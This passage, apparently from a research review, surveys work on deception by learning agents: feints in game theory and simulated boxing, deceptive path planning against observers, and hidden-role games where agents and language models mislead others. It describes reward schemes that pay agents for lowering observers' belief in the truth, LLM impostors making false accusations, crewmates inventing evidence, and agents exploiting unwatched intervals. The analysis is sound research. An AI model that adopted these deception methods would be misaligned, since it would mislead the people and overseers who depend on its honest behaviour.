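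Blumenkamp and Prorok also put the self-interested agent in a walled-off half of the grid, where it could still exchange messages but had no squares to compete for. Its messages then made no difference to anyone's score. When the team resumed training in the original tasks, it recovered nearly all its losses, and the self-interested agent scored lower than it had without communication. The teammates had learned to deal with a single liar whose policy was fixed. Blumenkamp and Prorok did not study the case where the liar also keeps learning, leaving it for later work.

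## Feints in simulated boxing and misleading routes

Lowe and colleagues' agents were not penalised for sending symbols, so training did not push them to drop messages that did nothing. Movements usually use up time or resources. A boxer that throws half a punch loses time it could have used to hit, and a truck that drives towards the wrong town burns fuel. A feint is a move towards the wrong target, made so that an opponent may take it for the real attack. Training should remove such moves unless they bring some benefit in return. That benefit need not come from giving the opponent a false belief, though, and a recent attempt to build feints into multi-agent learning measured only the benefit, not what the opponent believed.

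### When a costly move towards the wrong target pays

*Feints* (Hendricks and McAfee, 2006) analyses misdirection as a game, with the Allied invasion of France in 1944 as a leading example. The Allies meant to land in Normandy but wanted the German command to expect them at Calais. They set up inflatable tanks near Dover, sent radio traffic for an army that did not exist, and dropped two bombs on Calais for every one on Normandy. Nineteen German divisions stayed at Calais after the landings.

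In the simplest version of the game, an attacker (the sender) divides one unit of force between two sites. Only one site matters, and only the attacker knows which. It sends a share $x$ to the real target and the rest to the other site. The defender (the receiver) then gets a report naming the site that seems to be drawing the larger force. The report names the real target with probability $p(x)$, which rises from 0 when $x = 0$ to 1 when $x = 1$. The defender also has one unit of force. It places $y_\alpha$ at the real target if the report names that site and $y_\beta$ if the report names the other one. The attacker's payoff is the difference in force at the real target:

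$$x - \left[\,p(x)\,y_\alpha + (1 - p(x))\,y_\beta\,\right].$$

Each bit of force that the attacker moves away from the target weakens it there by the same amount. In return, the report becomes less likely to name the target, which lowers the expected defence. A slightly larger feint therefore pays as long as

$$p'(x)\,(y_\alpha - y_\beta) > 1,$$

where $p'(x)$ is the rate at which the report responds to a shift of force. If the defender ignores reports, $y_\alpha$ equals $y_\beta$ and no feint pays.

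Hendricks and McAfee find two kinds of equilibrium. When the report is unreliable about how the attacker has divided its force, sending even a small party to the wrong site makes it much less reliable, so the attacker always feints but keeps most of its force for the real target. When the report nearly always names the site with the larger force, a small feint achieves nothing, and the attacker has to send more than half its force to the wrong site. It can't do this every time, because the defender would guard whichever site the report did not name, so it randomises between an all-out attack and a very large feint.

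Suppose the report is almost perfectly reliable. In equilibrium the defender puts 3/4 of its force at the site named. An all-out attack then earns 1 − 3/4, or 1/4. A feint with just over half the force leaves just under 1/2 at the real target against a defence of 1/4, so it also earns about 1/4. If instead a tiny feint makes the report worthless, the defender splits its force evenly and the attacker earns 1/2. The attacker does worst between these extremes, when $p(x) = x$. The defender can then send everything to the named site. Each unit of force moved to a feint gains the attacker exactly as much as it loses at the real target, so the attacker earns 0.

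As with bluffing, the defender knows the attacker's strategy and its beliefs are right on average. But a feint can draw the defender's troops to the wrong site without distorting its beliefs. If the report is reliable and the defender cares only about its average result, the attacker randomises so that either report leaves the defender exactly as unsure as before. The defender still sends more than half its force to the named site, because otherwise the attacker would stop feinting and the reports would become informative again. A researcher who tracked only the defender's probabilities would therefore find no deception. But the defender has been deceived on the behavioural definition of belief, because most of its troops are in the wrong place after every successful feint.

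Hendricks and McAfee conclude that feints must succeed at least some of the time, since a rational attacker would not otherwise accept the loss they involve. A detour that reduces the agent's reward is therefore better evidence of deception than a message that doesn't, because it is less likely to be an idle habit if it survives long training. The inference is weaker when the loss is small, as it was for the robots that kept shining near food. It also doesn't show how the detour makes up for the lost reward. The thief's step to the left carried a small penalty too, and either reaching the shadow or fooling the guard would have made up for it.

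A player can mislead an enemy without giving anything up if some enemies reason badly. *Lying for Strategic Advantage* (Crawford, 2003) started from the same D-Day example but assumed that sending the misleading message used no resources. When some players have limited reasoning, rational players in many cases exploit them without being fooled themselves. Agents that are still learning may resemble the players with limited reasoning.

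### Feints assembled from unfinished punches

*Feint Behaviors and Strategies* (Liu and Peng, 2024) gives simulated boxers the ability to feint. It divides an attack into three sequences of small movements. The stretch-out sequence brings the fist towards the opponent, the reward sequence makes contact and scores, and the retract sequence brings the arm back. The retract sequence is roughly the stretch-out sequence in reverse, because the body has to finish in about the posture it started in.

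This symmetry lets a program make feints out of real attacks. It can cut the stretch-out sequence at any point and play it backwards, so that the boxer starts a punch and then withdraws it. It can do the same with the last part of the retract sequence. It can also find two moments with similar postures, one before contact and one after, and remove the contact by joining the movement before the first moment to the movement after the second. Liu and Peng call these patterns palindrome-directed templates.

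A feint scores nothing by itself, so the program pairs it with a follow-up attack. It chooses the follow-up first and then searches backwards for a feint that ends in the posture where that attack begins. In one of the paper's illustrations, a fake punch to the head brings up the opponent's guard, and a hook to the waist then knocks the opponent down. The feint must be long enough that the follow-up lands after the opponent has finished blocking, but short enough that it lands before the opponent's next punch.

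Liu and Peng added reward terms for timing and position to help the boxers choose good feints. The timing term is

$$R_{\text{time}} = \lambda_{\text{short}} \left( \sum_{t \,\in\, \text{feint}} \alpha_t r_t + \sum_{t \,\in\, \text{follow-up}} \alpha_t r_t \right) + \lambda_{\text{long}}\, \frac{1}{T} \sum_{t \,\in\, \text{later}} \beta_t r_t ,$$

where $r_t$ is the game's reward at step $t$ and $T$ marks the end of the planning period. The weights $\alpha_t$ are small during the feint and large during the follow-up, the $\beta_t$ weight later rewards, and $\lambda_{\text{short}}$ and $\lambda_{\text{long}}$ start at 0.67 and 0.33. The position term is

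$$R_{\text{position}} = D_f\!\left(\rho_{\pi_i',\,\pi_{-i}} \,\middle\|\, \rho_{\pi_i,\,\pi_{-i}}\right),$$

where $\rho$ describes how often the boxers end up in each combination of positions and movements. $D_f$ measures how far this pattern changes when boxer $i$ switches from its ordinary policy $\pi_i$ to one with feints, $\pi_i'$. Like Jaques and colleagues' influence reward, the position term pays for making a difference, whether or not any opponent makes a mistake.

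Each feinting boxer has a second policy for feints. When a valuable attack is within reach but the ordinary policy is unlikely to choose it, the program simulates a feint and a follow-up. It uses them in the real game if they do better than the ordinary policy.

Liu and Peng tested this in a boxing game with 22 moves built from more than 250 small actions. They used four standard multi-agent learning algorithms (MADDPG, MASAC, MATD3 and MAD3PG). Training ran for 75,000 iterations in one-on-one fights and 150,000 in three-on-three fights. In each case, they first trained every boxer without feints and then gave feints to one boxer.

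Without feints, the boxers mostly earned similar rewards, although one of the pair trained with MASAC seemed to earn more. When one boxer could feint, it earned clearly more than its opponent under all four algorithms. In the three-on-three fights, it also earned more than its teammates, who were rewarded separately. These gains are in the game's own points, without the added reward terms. The paper plots them as curves, without exact values or error bars. Feints generally added less than 5% to the running time.

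The paper also reports a 1.98-fold improvement, which is easy to mistake for a gain in reward. It comes from a separate test in a six-player game adapted from AlphaStar, and it concerns exploitability, the total amount that players could gain by each switching to their best response:

$$\sum_i \left[ \max_{\pi_i'} R_i(\pi_i', \pi_{-i}) - R_i(\pi_i, \pi_{-i}) \right].$$

The gain available from a change of policy is 0 at an equilibrium. It was about 0.097 for agents without feints and about half that, 0.049, for agents with them. Liu and Peng interpret this as greater diversity of play. They calculated the gain with their own reward formula instead of the game's score, and it doesn't measure how often a feint fooled anyone.

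The other tests measure rewards, the variety of policies and computing time, but not what the opponents expected. The feinting boxer may well have won because its opponents guarded the wrong place. But some of its advantage could have come from planning, because it also had a second policy and could try out sequences of moves in advance, which its opponents could not. An experimenter could separate the two effects by giving a boxer the same planner but replacing the feints with harmless preparatory moves, such as sidesteps of the same length. The opponent's reaction would also be fairly easy to check, because the experimenter can query its policy for the probability of guarding the head after half a punch and after some other movement.

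Liu and Peng supplied the templates and decided when the program should consider them, so the experiment doesn't show that boxers would discover feints on their own. Liu and Peng argue that existing learning methods cannot model feints effectively because feints need active planning. Untaught feints could have appeared among the boxers trained without templates, but the paper reports only those boxers' rewards.

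### Hiding the true and showing the false

Research on deceptive path planning does measure what an observer believes. An agent travels to one of several possible goals while the observer tries to work out which. The observer is usually a program, so researchers can read the probability it gives each goal at every step. *Deceptive Reinforcement Learning for Privacy-Preserving Planning* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2021) borrows two terms from the military theorists J. Bowyer Bell and Barton Whaley. Dissimulation is "hiding the true", for example by taking a road that could lead to any of three towns. Simulation is "showing the false", for example by driving toward a town that isn't the destination.

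Their observer judges each goal by how efficient the route would be if the agent were going there. Let $Q_g(s,a)$ be the total reward an agent with goal $g$ could expect after taking action $a$ in state $s$. For an observed route $o$, the observer adds up how far each step fell short of the best one:

$$\Delta_g(o) = \sum_{(s,a) \in o} \left( Q_g(s,a) - \max_{a'} Q_g(s,a') \right).$$

The total is 0 if every step was ideal for $g$ and negative otherwise. The observer then sets $P(g \mid o)$ proportional to $P(g)\,e^{\Delta_g(o)}$, where $P(g)$ is the probability it assigned to $g$ before the agent set off.

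The measure of dissimulation is the entropy of these probabilities:

$$H = -\sum_{g} P(g \mid o) \log_2 P(g \mid o).$$

The measure of simulation is the probability of the likeliest false goal minus the probability of the real one, averaged over the steps of the route. With three possible goals, a single step might look like this:

| Real goal | First false goal | Second false goal | Entropy (bits) | Simulation value |
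|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.92 | −0.7 |
| 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1.58 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.92 | +0.7 |

Entropy is the same in the first and last rows, although one observer is right and the other is badly fooled. An agent that maximises entropy will therefore try to keep the observer undecided, even when it could convince the observer of something false. Dissimulation in this sense means concealment, while a positive simulation value indicates a false belief.

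To train such an agent, its designer needs a reward that depends on what the observer thinks. Melkior Ornik and Ufuk Topcu introduced the belief-induced reward, $L(s, a, s', b)$, which depends on the observer's belief $b$ as well as on the state, the action and the next state $s'$. Liu and colleagues suggest one form:

$$L = (1 - \omega)\, r(s, a, s') + \omega\, d(o),$$

where $r$ is the ordinary reward, $d$ is a measure of deception such as the simulation value, and $\omega$ sets how much deception matters. An agent with this reward profits from the observer's error even if the observer never acts on it. A boxer rewarded only for hits profits from a false belief only when it opens the opponent's guard. If an agent with a belief-induced reward learns to mislead, the effect on the observer is clearly no by-product, but the result says little about whether an ordinary task would teach the same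 thing.

In practice, Liu and colleagues use simpler rules. Their ambiguity model takes the highest-entropy step among those that still make progress towards the real goal. Their irrationality model mixes in steps that make little sense for any goal. Over an average route, the simulation value was −0.24 for an honest agent, −0.16 for the ambiguity model, −0.13 for a mildly irrational agent and −0.009 for a strongly irrational one. Some of the strongly irrational agent's routes were more than four times as long as necessary. All four values are negative, so on average the observer still rated the real goal at least as likely as the best false one. The ambiguous and irrational agents mostly made the observer less certain and seldom led it to a false belief.

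Liu and colleagues also showed partial routes to 69 people and told them that the agent might try to hide its destination. After seeing a quarter of a route, people did little better than chance. Early on, even the honest agent had a positive simulation value. Liu and colleagues attribute this to people expecting a trick and discounting the obvious goal. Guessing could produce the same result, because the measure uses whichever false goal the person favours. If people put all their confidence in one of three goals at random, they will be wrong two times in three, and the average simulation value will be +1/3. In either case, an observer can hold a false belief that the sender did nothing to cause.

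### A pursuer that follows its best guess

A false belief helps the sender only if it changes what the receiver does. *Deceptive Reinforcement Learning in Model-Free Domains* (Lewis and Miller, 2023) tested this with an agent that carries valuable cargo to one of several goals and a pirate that tries to get there first. The pirate estimates the probability of each goal and heads for the most likely one.

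The DEAM agent improves on the older ambiguity model, which learned the value of actions by training on honest routes to each goal. When the older model tried to travel ambiguously between those routes, it entered states it had rarely visited in training and chose poor actions. DEAM uses its deceptive policy during training, so it trains on the routes it will later take.

| Agent | Captured by the pirate on grid maps |
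|---|---|
| DEAM | 54.0% |
| Ambiguity model, calculated from a full map | 57.1% |
| Honest agent | 64.5% |
| Ambiguity model, learned from experience | 79.5% |

DEAM was captured less often than the honest agent, but Lewis and Miller had expected a larger difference. They found two ways in which deception failed to help or did harm. Sometimes a detour lowered the probability the pirate assigned to the real goal, but not enough to change its first choice, so the pirate kept going the right way while the agent lost time. At other times the pirate switched to a false goal that lay on its way to the real one, so its path hardly changed. These runs count as deception under a definition based only on belief, but the deception gained the agent nothing, so task reward alone would not reinforce it.

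The ambiguity model that learned from experience, the agent with the highest capture rate, seemed the most deceptive towards the end of its routes in a second set of tests, which used continuous movement. Lewis and Miller attribute this to the many runs in which it never reached its goal. It is hard to tell where a lost agent is heading, so an observer's confusion is weak evidence of deception unless the agent is also good at its task.

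More recent work varies what the observer infers and how often it looks. *Deceptive Sequential Decision-Making via Regularized Policy Optimization* (Kim, Benvenuti and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three kinds of deception by what the observer concludes. Diversionary deception leads it to any false conclusion, targeted deception leads it to a particular false conclusion, and equivocal deception leads it to believe that a true and a false explanation are equally good. Equivocal deception is close to dissimulation. These definitions don't require the observer to have a reward of its own, so they can apply to an observer that only watches.

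In one test, observers tried to identify the one real agent among five in a computer network by inferring each agent's rewards from its behaviour. With a low weight on diversionary deception, the most elaborate observer, which used a neural network, identified the real agent in all 100 runs. It never did so at a weight of 0.4 but succeeded 42 times at 0.9, so increasing the weight did not always make the deception more effective. The system kept at least 98% of its best possible reward. This was probably easier because the four decoys' rewards were only 1% as large as the real agent's, so they could behave oddly with almost no loss of reward.

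*Online Learning of Deceptive Policies under Intermittent Observation* (Puthumanaillam, Padmanabhan and colleagues, 2025) studies observers that look only occasionally. An agent can exploit the intervals when it is unwatched without giving the observer a new false belief about what it has seen.

The observers in the earlier route-planning work do not learn. *Repeated Deceptive Path Planning against Learnable Observer* (Cao, Xu and colleagues, May 2026) reports tests with an observer that does. This observer was first trained only on honest routes. In each of 400 episodes, it received the first 40% to 60% of a route and guessed the goal. It then updated its neural network using the full route and the correct goal.

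At first the ambiguity model deceived this observer well. But it kept taking much the same route, and the observer soon learned where that route led. An observer who has seen a winding route often enough can identify the goal from it as reliably as from a straight one. This agrees with Hendricks and McAfee's argument that a large feint fails if the sender always makes it.

An agent that adjusted its policy after each episode also fell behind, because it was always responding to the observer's previous version. Cao and colleagues' method, DeMP, makes the same adjustments but also revises the policy they start from to account for how the observer is likely to change. The observer consistently assigned the real goal a lower probability under DeMP than under the other methods, though DeMP's routes were slightly longer. When a pirate acted on the observer's guesses, capture rates still rose for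 every method as the observer gained experience, but more slowly for DeMP.

DeMP received the observer's predictions after every episode, which an enemy would be unlikely to provide. Its training also pushed those predictions towards equal probabilities for all goals. It therefore sustained mainly dissimulation, with the sender staying hard to predict.

### Evidence for an untaught feint

Suppose boxers trained only on the points they score, without feint templates or rewards for changing an opponent's beliefs, begin to throw half a punch at the head before a hook to the waist. The half punch might turn the body into position for the hook and look like a feint only as a by-product. The raised arm might block the opponent's view of the other fist, which would be exploitation of partial observability. Or the half punch might draw the opponent's guard up to the head, which would be misdirection.

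The tests used for the thief also apply to the boxer. Retraining the boxer against an opponent that cannot see it corresponds to blindfolding the guard, and making the boxer's arm transparent corresponds to lighting the dark strip. If the half punch disappears in the first test but persists in the second, it is probably misdirection. Because a half punch takes time, the experimenters should also check that it appears in several independent training runs and that boxers score more with it than with the hook alone.

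The opponent's reaction also needs a direct test. Its guard should move towards the head more often after a half punch than after another movement of the same length. This isn't enough on its own because, as the pirate's runs show, a real reaction may not help the sender. In a simulation, experimenters can let the boxer throw the half punch but make the opponent respond as it would have if there had been no half punch. If the hook lands just as often, the half punch is increasing the boxer's reward in some way other than through the opponent's reaction.

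Finally, the experimenters should count how often the boxer finishes the punches it starts. If it finishes most of them, the opponent has good reason to protect its head, and the feint works like a bluff against a receiver whose beliefs are right on average. If nearly all are fakes and the opponent still raises its guard, the opponent is acting on an outdated belief. Resuming the opponent's training would then show whether the boxer stops feinting or settles at a lower rate that still works.

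## Hidden-role games: Rescue the General and Among Us

In a hidden-role game, players don't know who is on their side and have to work it out from what the others do and say. In the video game Among Us, for example, one or more impostors kill crewmates while pretending to work alongside them. The most important belief in these games is the receiver's belief about the sender's role. Researchers have rewarded agents directly for distorting that belief, and have also studied how agents behave when they are rewarded only for the result of the game.

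### Rescue the General

*Learning to Deceive in Multi-Agent Hidden Role Games* (Aitchison, Benke and Sweetser, 2022) introduced a game called Rescue the General. In its main version, four blue soldiers, one red soldier and one green soldier move around a map of 32 by 32 tiles. The blue soldiers know the direction of a general and must drag him to the edge of the map, which takes at least two of them. The red soldier doesn't know where the general is and tries to find and kill him. The green soldier is a lumberjack with no stake in what happens to the general.

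Red can see six tiles away, and blue and green can see five. Each soldier has its own colour, so the others can remember what it did earlier, but only red can see which team it belongs to. Soldiers can only move and shoot, not talk, so a blue soldier has to recognise its teammates by their behaviour.

| Event | Red | Green | Blue |
|---|---|---|---|
| General killed | 10 | 0 | −10 |
| General rescued | −10 | 0 | up to 10 in total |
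| Time runs out | 5 | 0 | −5 |
| Green harvests a tree | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Blue's total reward for a rescue includes small rewards for reaching the general and moving him towards the edge, and none of these rewards depends on what any player believes.

### A bonus for misleading others about a role

Aitchison and colleagues then added a reward that does depend on belief, using a method they call Bayesian belief manipulation. Suppose that a sender $i$ takes action $a$ in view of a receiver $j$. Let $\pi_z(a \mid h)$ be the probability that a player with role $z$ would take this action after a history $h$ of observations, and let $P_j(z)$ be the probability that the receiver gives to the sender having role $z$. If $*$ is the sender's true role, Bayes' rule gives

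$$P_j(* \mid a) = P_j(*)\,\rho, \qquad \rho = \frac{\pi_*(a \mid h)}{\sum_z \pi_z(a \mid h)\,P_j(z)}.$$

The receiver multiplies its belief in the truth by $\rho$, which the paper calls the Bayes factor. The sender's bonus is $-\log \rho$, which is negative when the action gave the sender away ($\rho > 1$) and positive when it misled the receiver ($\rho < 1$).

In this formula, $h$ is the history the receiver believes the sender has observed. The sender can't observe this belief, so it has to estimate it. In practice, a separate network predicts what the receiver would expect the sender to do in each role. This network is trained to match the receiver's actual expectations, which are available during training, and the agents don't need it afterwards.

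Suppose a blue soldier is watching the red soldier. Of the five other soldiers, one is red, one is green and three are blue, so the watcher starts with probabilities of 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6 that the soldier it is watching is red, green or blue. The next table uses invented action probabilities and natural logarithms.

| What red does | If red | If green | If blue | $\rho$ | Probability of red afterwards | Bonus |
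|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shoots at the general, and the watcher thinks the shooter can see him | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 3.57 | 0.71 | −1.27 |
| Fires the same shot, but the watcher thinks the shooter can't see him | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 1 | 0.20 | 0 |
| Walks up to a tree | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.10 | +0.69 |

The same shot loses 1.27 in the first row and nothing in the second, where the watcher has an innocent explanation for it. Red also gains nothing by trying to deceive a player who already knows its role. If $P_j(*)$ is 1, the numerator and denominator are equal, so $\rho$ is 1 and the bonus is 0.

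The method also doesn't penalise an act that red believes nobody has seen, except that it still counts a random tenth of the players who are out of sight. Aitchison and colleagues note that their model can't handle cases where a player who missed a killing finds the body later.

The bonus therefore separates misdirection from exploitation of partial observability. If red kills the general while nobody is looking, it gets 10 points from the game and little or nothing from the bonus. Red does get a bonus for walking up to a tree in front of a blue soldier, even if this doesn't help it win. But the separation isn't complete, because red can avoid the penalty for acting in view by waiting for a witness to leave. A rising bonus may just mean that red has become more discreet, and only a bonus above zero indicates that red is lowering anyone's belief in the truth.

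It is hard to keep the bonus above zero if the receiver is well informed. Suppose that the receiver is right about both the sender's policy and its situation. Write $\bar\pi$ for the average in the denominator of $\rho$, which is what the receiver expects from a player whose role it doesn't know. The sender's average bonus is then

$$\sum_a \pi_*(a)\left(-\log \frac{\pi_*(a)}{\bar\pi(a)}\right) = -D_{KL}\left(\pi_* \,\middle\|\, \bar\pi\right) \le 0.$$

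Kuhn poker shows how a particular bet can mislead a well-informed receiver even though the sender gives away more than it hides over many hands. Suppose the receiver holds a Queen and the sender bluffs with one Jack in six. Betting the Jack lowers the receiver's belief in the Jack from 0.5 to 0.25 and earns the sender a bonus of 0.69. In the other five cases the sender checks, which raises that belief from 0.5 to 0.625 and loses 0.22. The sender's average bonus with a Jack is therefore about −0.07.

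Red can do no better against such a receiver than to act like an average player, which earns a bonus of zero. To earn more, red needs a receiver that is wrong about red's policy or about what red has seen. A blue soldier with a view of five tiles will often be wrong about what red has seen. But the network that calculates the bonus can also be inaccurate, so a high bonus doesn't prove that the receiver has a false belief.

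### Hiding a goal from an unknown observer

Against a well-informed receiver, the average bonus is essentially a penalty that other researchers had already used to teach agents to conceal their goals. Strouse, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2018), in *Learning to Share and Hide Intentions using Information Regularization*, considered an agent, Alice, who knows which of several goals carries the reward. A second agent, Bob, has to infer the goal by watching her. Alice trains alone, without Bob or any model of him, to maximise

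$$E[r] + \beta\, I(A; G \mid S), \qquad I(A; G \mid S) = E\left[D_{KL}\left(\pi_g \,\middle\|\, \pi_0\right)\right].$$

Here $I$ is the mutual information between her actions and her goal in a given state, $\pi_g$ is her policy when the goal is $g$, and $\pi_0$ is the average of her policies over all goals. A positive $\beta$ rewards her for revealing the goal, and a negative $\beta$ rewards her for hiding it. A second version uses only the states she visits, for observers who can see where she is but not what she does.

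In a 5-by-5 grid, the goal was in the top left or top right corner. With a negative $\beta$, Alice went straight up and turned only when she had to. Strouse and colleagues then froze her policy and trained Bob to watch her. He took about 30% longer to reach the goal than he did with an Alice who revealed it. Hiding the goal didn't lengthen Alice's route, because going up first is as short as any other way.

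In another game, Alice could fetch a key that opened only the right door or walk further for a master key that opened both. Without the penalty, she never took the master key, and Bob tied with her or beat her in nearly every episode. With the penalty, she took the master key from about half of her starting positions, and Bob tied with her or beat her in much less than half of episodes.

Mutual information is lowest at zero, when Bob's probabilities for the goal are the same as before he started watching. This method can therefore teach concealment but cannot reward Alice for convincing Bob of something false. Strouse and colleagues' algorithm adds its information term to the reward, although Aitchison and colleagues say their method differs because it puts deception into the reward, which lets agents plan ahead for it. The more important difference is that red estimates what a particular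 receiver thinks it has seen, and can benefit when the receiver is wrong.

### What the bonus changed

Aitchison and colleagues compared two groups of four training runs, each lasting 300 million agent steps. Every agent had the network that estimates the bonus, but red received the bonus in only one group. In early tests, the bonus had supplied about a quarter of red's reward. The ranges below are 95% confidence intervals.

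| | Red without the bonus | Red with the bonus |
|---|---|---|
| Blue's average probability for players' true roles | 0.707 ± 0.07 | 0.617 ± 0.08 |
| Red's score at the end of training | −8.71 ± 0.04 | −7.21 ± 0.58 |

Aitchison and colleagues calculate that a blue soldier who knew its own role and judged the rest by team size alone would score 0.659. They conclude that deceptive red players made blue worse at predicting roles than if it had observed nothing. The evidence for this is weak, because the interval around blue's score of 0.617 runs from about 0.54 to 0.70, which includes 0.659 and overlaps with the other group's interval. Two groups can differ even when their intervals overlap, but each group here had only four runs.

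The figure of 0.659 is itself puzzling. Such a soldier would give its own role a probability of 1, each of the other three blue soldiers 0.6, and red and green 0.2 each. The paper uses geometric averages, and the geometric average here is

$$\left(1 \times 0.6^3 \times 0.2^2\right)^{1/6} \approx 0.45.$$

In half of the training games, one player was missing from the start, which would change the result, but the paper doesn't show its calculation. If 0.45 is closer to the correct value, blue learned a lot by watching, even when red was trying to mislead it.

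The measure also covers every player's role, not just red's. If red behaves like a lumberjack, blue may become less sure of red's role, green's or both, and a drop in the average doesn't show which belief changed. The most direct evidence of red's deception would be the probability blue assigned to the red player being red.

Red's improvement in score is statistically significant, though it appeared only at the end of training. If no game ran out of time, the improvement would mean that red won about 14% of games instead of 6%. Blue took longer to learn a winning strategy against deceptive red players but eventually reached the same level.

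Red may have won more often because blue mistook red's role. But the bonus also gave red feedback throughout the game, which could have helped it learn to move around and survive. Researchers could test this by retraining both groups with team colours visible to everyone. Any remaining advantage could not come from confusion about roles.

Without the bonus, red did not learn to deceive. Aitchison and colleagues suggest that either deception is worth less to red than they had expected or a good deceptive strategy is hard to learn. The second explanation fits the scores better, because red did better in the game itself when the bonus encouraged deception. Training without the bonus seems to have missed a better policy.

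### The lumberjack that looked deceptive

Aitchison and colleagues also calculated the bonus for players who didn't receive it. As they expected, blue's behaviour stayed honest, because blue soldiers need to recognise one another. Green's behaviour was honest at first but became increasingly deceptive by this measure. They suspect that red learned to imitate green, blue became hostile to anyone who looked green, and green had to hide its role to survive.

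This would be misdirection, since blue's mistake about what green is would let green live longer and harvest more trees. If this explanation is right, green should become deceptive only where red imitates it. Red didn't learn deception in the group without the bonus, so green's score should not rise there. If it rises equally in both groups, the explanation is wrong.

Green may look deceptive for two simpler reasons. First, blue can't always see why green moves as it does. A lumberjack walking towards a tree that blue can't see doesn't look like a lumberjack to blue. As green learns to cross the map to distant trees, more of its steps will look out of character, even though it gains nothing from what blue believes. Second, green might harvest the trees faster as it improves and have nothing left to do, while a blue soldier who doesn't know that the trees are gone would still expect it to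 chop wood.

Retraining the agents with shots from blue that can't hurt green could separate these explanations. Green would no longer need to hide, so if Aitchison and colleagues are right, its score should stay near zero. If the score rises anyway, the experimenters could show blue where all the remaining trees are. The rise should then disappear if it was a by-product of blue not knowing this.

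### Language models that learn to accuse

In Among Us, players can also lie in words. For *Training Language Models for Social Deduction with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Sarkar, Xia and colleagues (2025) built a text version with four crewmates and one impostor in a small grid of rooms. Crewmates win by finishing their tasks or voting out the impostor, but they can't see anything while doing a task. The impostor wins by killing crewmates until only one is left. When a player reports a body, everyone speaks twice, in messages of at most 20 tokens (words or parts of words), and then votes.

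Before the discussion and after each message, the program asks every living crewmate how it would vote. Let $\pi^k(q \mid \tau_t^k)$ be the probability that crewmate $k$ would vote for the true impostor $q$, given everything it has seen and heard. A crewmate who has just spoken receives

$$r_t = B_t - B_{t'}, \qquad B_t = \sum_k \pi^k(q \mid \tau_t^k),$$

where $t'$ is the time of the previous survey. The impostor receives the same quantity with the sign reversed. Crewmates also learn to identify the impostor from the correct answer, so that they have a reason to listen.

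Like Bayesian belief manipulation, this method rewards the impostor for lowering belief in the truth, but the change in belief is calculated from the receivers' networks instead of the sender's estimate. It rewards concealment as well as false accusation, because an impostor who leaves the crewmates completely unsure can receive as much reward as one who frames an innocent player.

The trained crewmates won about twice as often as crewmates trained only on the game's ordinary rewards. When both sides kept training against earlier versions of each other, the crewmates' win rate settled between 51% and 56%. The impostors learned to copy the crewmates' way of talking and to accuse someone else, sometimes successfully. Impostors without this training did the same to a lesser degree when their opponents were strong. Sarkar and colleagues attribute this to language models' tendency to imitate the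 text they are given. Some of the counter-accusations may therefore have begun as imitation, which training then strengthened because it worked.

The crewmates also lied, often by accusing the right player with invented evidence. In one game, a crewmate correctly identified Red as the impostor but claimed that Red had killed Blue, who was still taking part in the discussion. The crewmates' reward depended on how persuasive their messages were, not whether they were true. Invented evidence is a lie by Sobel's definition, but in these cases it gives the other crewmates a more accurate belief about who the impostor is and helps them win. A measure of deception based only on the impostor's identity would classify the lie as helpful information.

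Sarkar and colleagues are unsure why crewmates invent evidence, because a small model may do so when it fails to remember what it saw. Training copies of the crewmates with and without the speaking reward and comparing how many false statements they make would help show whether the reward is the cause. If it is, the copies trained with the reward should make more false statements, especially when they have seen nothing useful.

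In early versions, crewmates sometimes learned to stay silent and vote out whoever spoke. Since only the impostor spoke, they could identify it regardless of what it said. Sarkar and colleagues prevented this by keeping one crewmate's policy fixed, so that the others couldn't rely on a private convention.

Impostors can also deceive by what they do. In this version of the game, an impostor who waits in a room looks exactly like a crewmate doing a task. It may be waiting because it can't kill again yet (a by-product), because it wants a witness to leave (exploitation of partial observability), or because it wants to look busy (misdirection). *Among Us* studies based on meeting transcripts leave this behaviour out. *Lies We Can See* (2026) introduces a three-dimensional version in Minecraft, where researchers can study players' movements along with their speech.

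### Vague answers and false ones

Language models can also play these games without any training on them. In O'Gara's *Hoodwinked* (2023), a text game with a hidden killer, the killers often denied their crimes and accused others. More advanced models were better killers in 18 of 24 comparisons, apparently because they were more persuasive, not because they acted differently. Such behaviour depends on the model's earlier training and its instructions, so it can't show what a model would learn from the game's rewards.

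Milkowski and Weninger (2026), in *Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems*, ran 1,100 games of Among Us between copies of Llama 3.2, with four to eight players. A second model, Gemini, sorted deceptive statements into three kinds:

- Falsification, or stating something the speaker knows to be false, made up 2.2%.
- Concealment, or leaving out relevant facts, made up 0.7%.
- Equivocation, or using vague language that misleads while remaining technically true, made up 91.2%.

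The remaining 6% had no usable label. Gemini agreed with human judges on 86% of a sample of 50 statements, while two human judges agreed with each other on 73%.

None of the three kinds predicted who would win. Equivocation was more common in games where players voted more people out, with a correlation of about 0.57, which Milkowski and Weninger interpret as a response to suspicion. But games with more votes also have more discussion, so the number of vague statements would rise even if the players' style never changed. The share of statements that are vague would be a better measure.

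Vagueness is also weak evidence of deception. One of the study's examples of equivocation is a player who claims to have been near Storage but says it "didn't really see what happened". An innocent crewmate could say this truthfully, but it would be false coming from the killer, who did see what happened. Milkowski and Weninger report the three kinds of deception for crewmates as well as impostors, so some of the apparent deception may be the way Llama talks. An experimenter could give the same model the same observations in both roles and compare its answers, so that only the impostor's extra vagueness would need explaining.

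*Telling FIBS* (2026), a study of methods for detecting deception, uses a much narrower standard for its Among Us data. A judge model decides whether a player's public statement is false given what that player knows. The data set keeps only statements that receive the same judgment twice and leaves out those that mislead without asserting a falsehood. That would exclude most of what Milkowski and Weninger count as deception. Crewmates in these games rarely lied, so the researchers instructed models to produce all 1,616 of the crewmates' lies. Sarkar and colleagues' crewmates lied often, which suggests that a reward for persuasion may affect lying more than being on the honest side does.

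### Bidders who revise their own instructions

False claims were far more common when language models bid for contracts. For *Evolving Deception*, Ying, Dai and colleagues (2026) created 50 scenarios in which two models compete for a client's business. In one, the client wants a website within 14 days for at most $5,000. One bidder can meet the budget but needs 21 days, and the other can finish in 10 days but charges at least $6,500. The client sees only what the bidders say. GPT-4o plays both the client and an auditor, which compares each statement with the bidder's private profile and counts any claim that conflicts with it.

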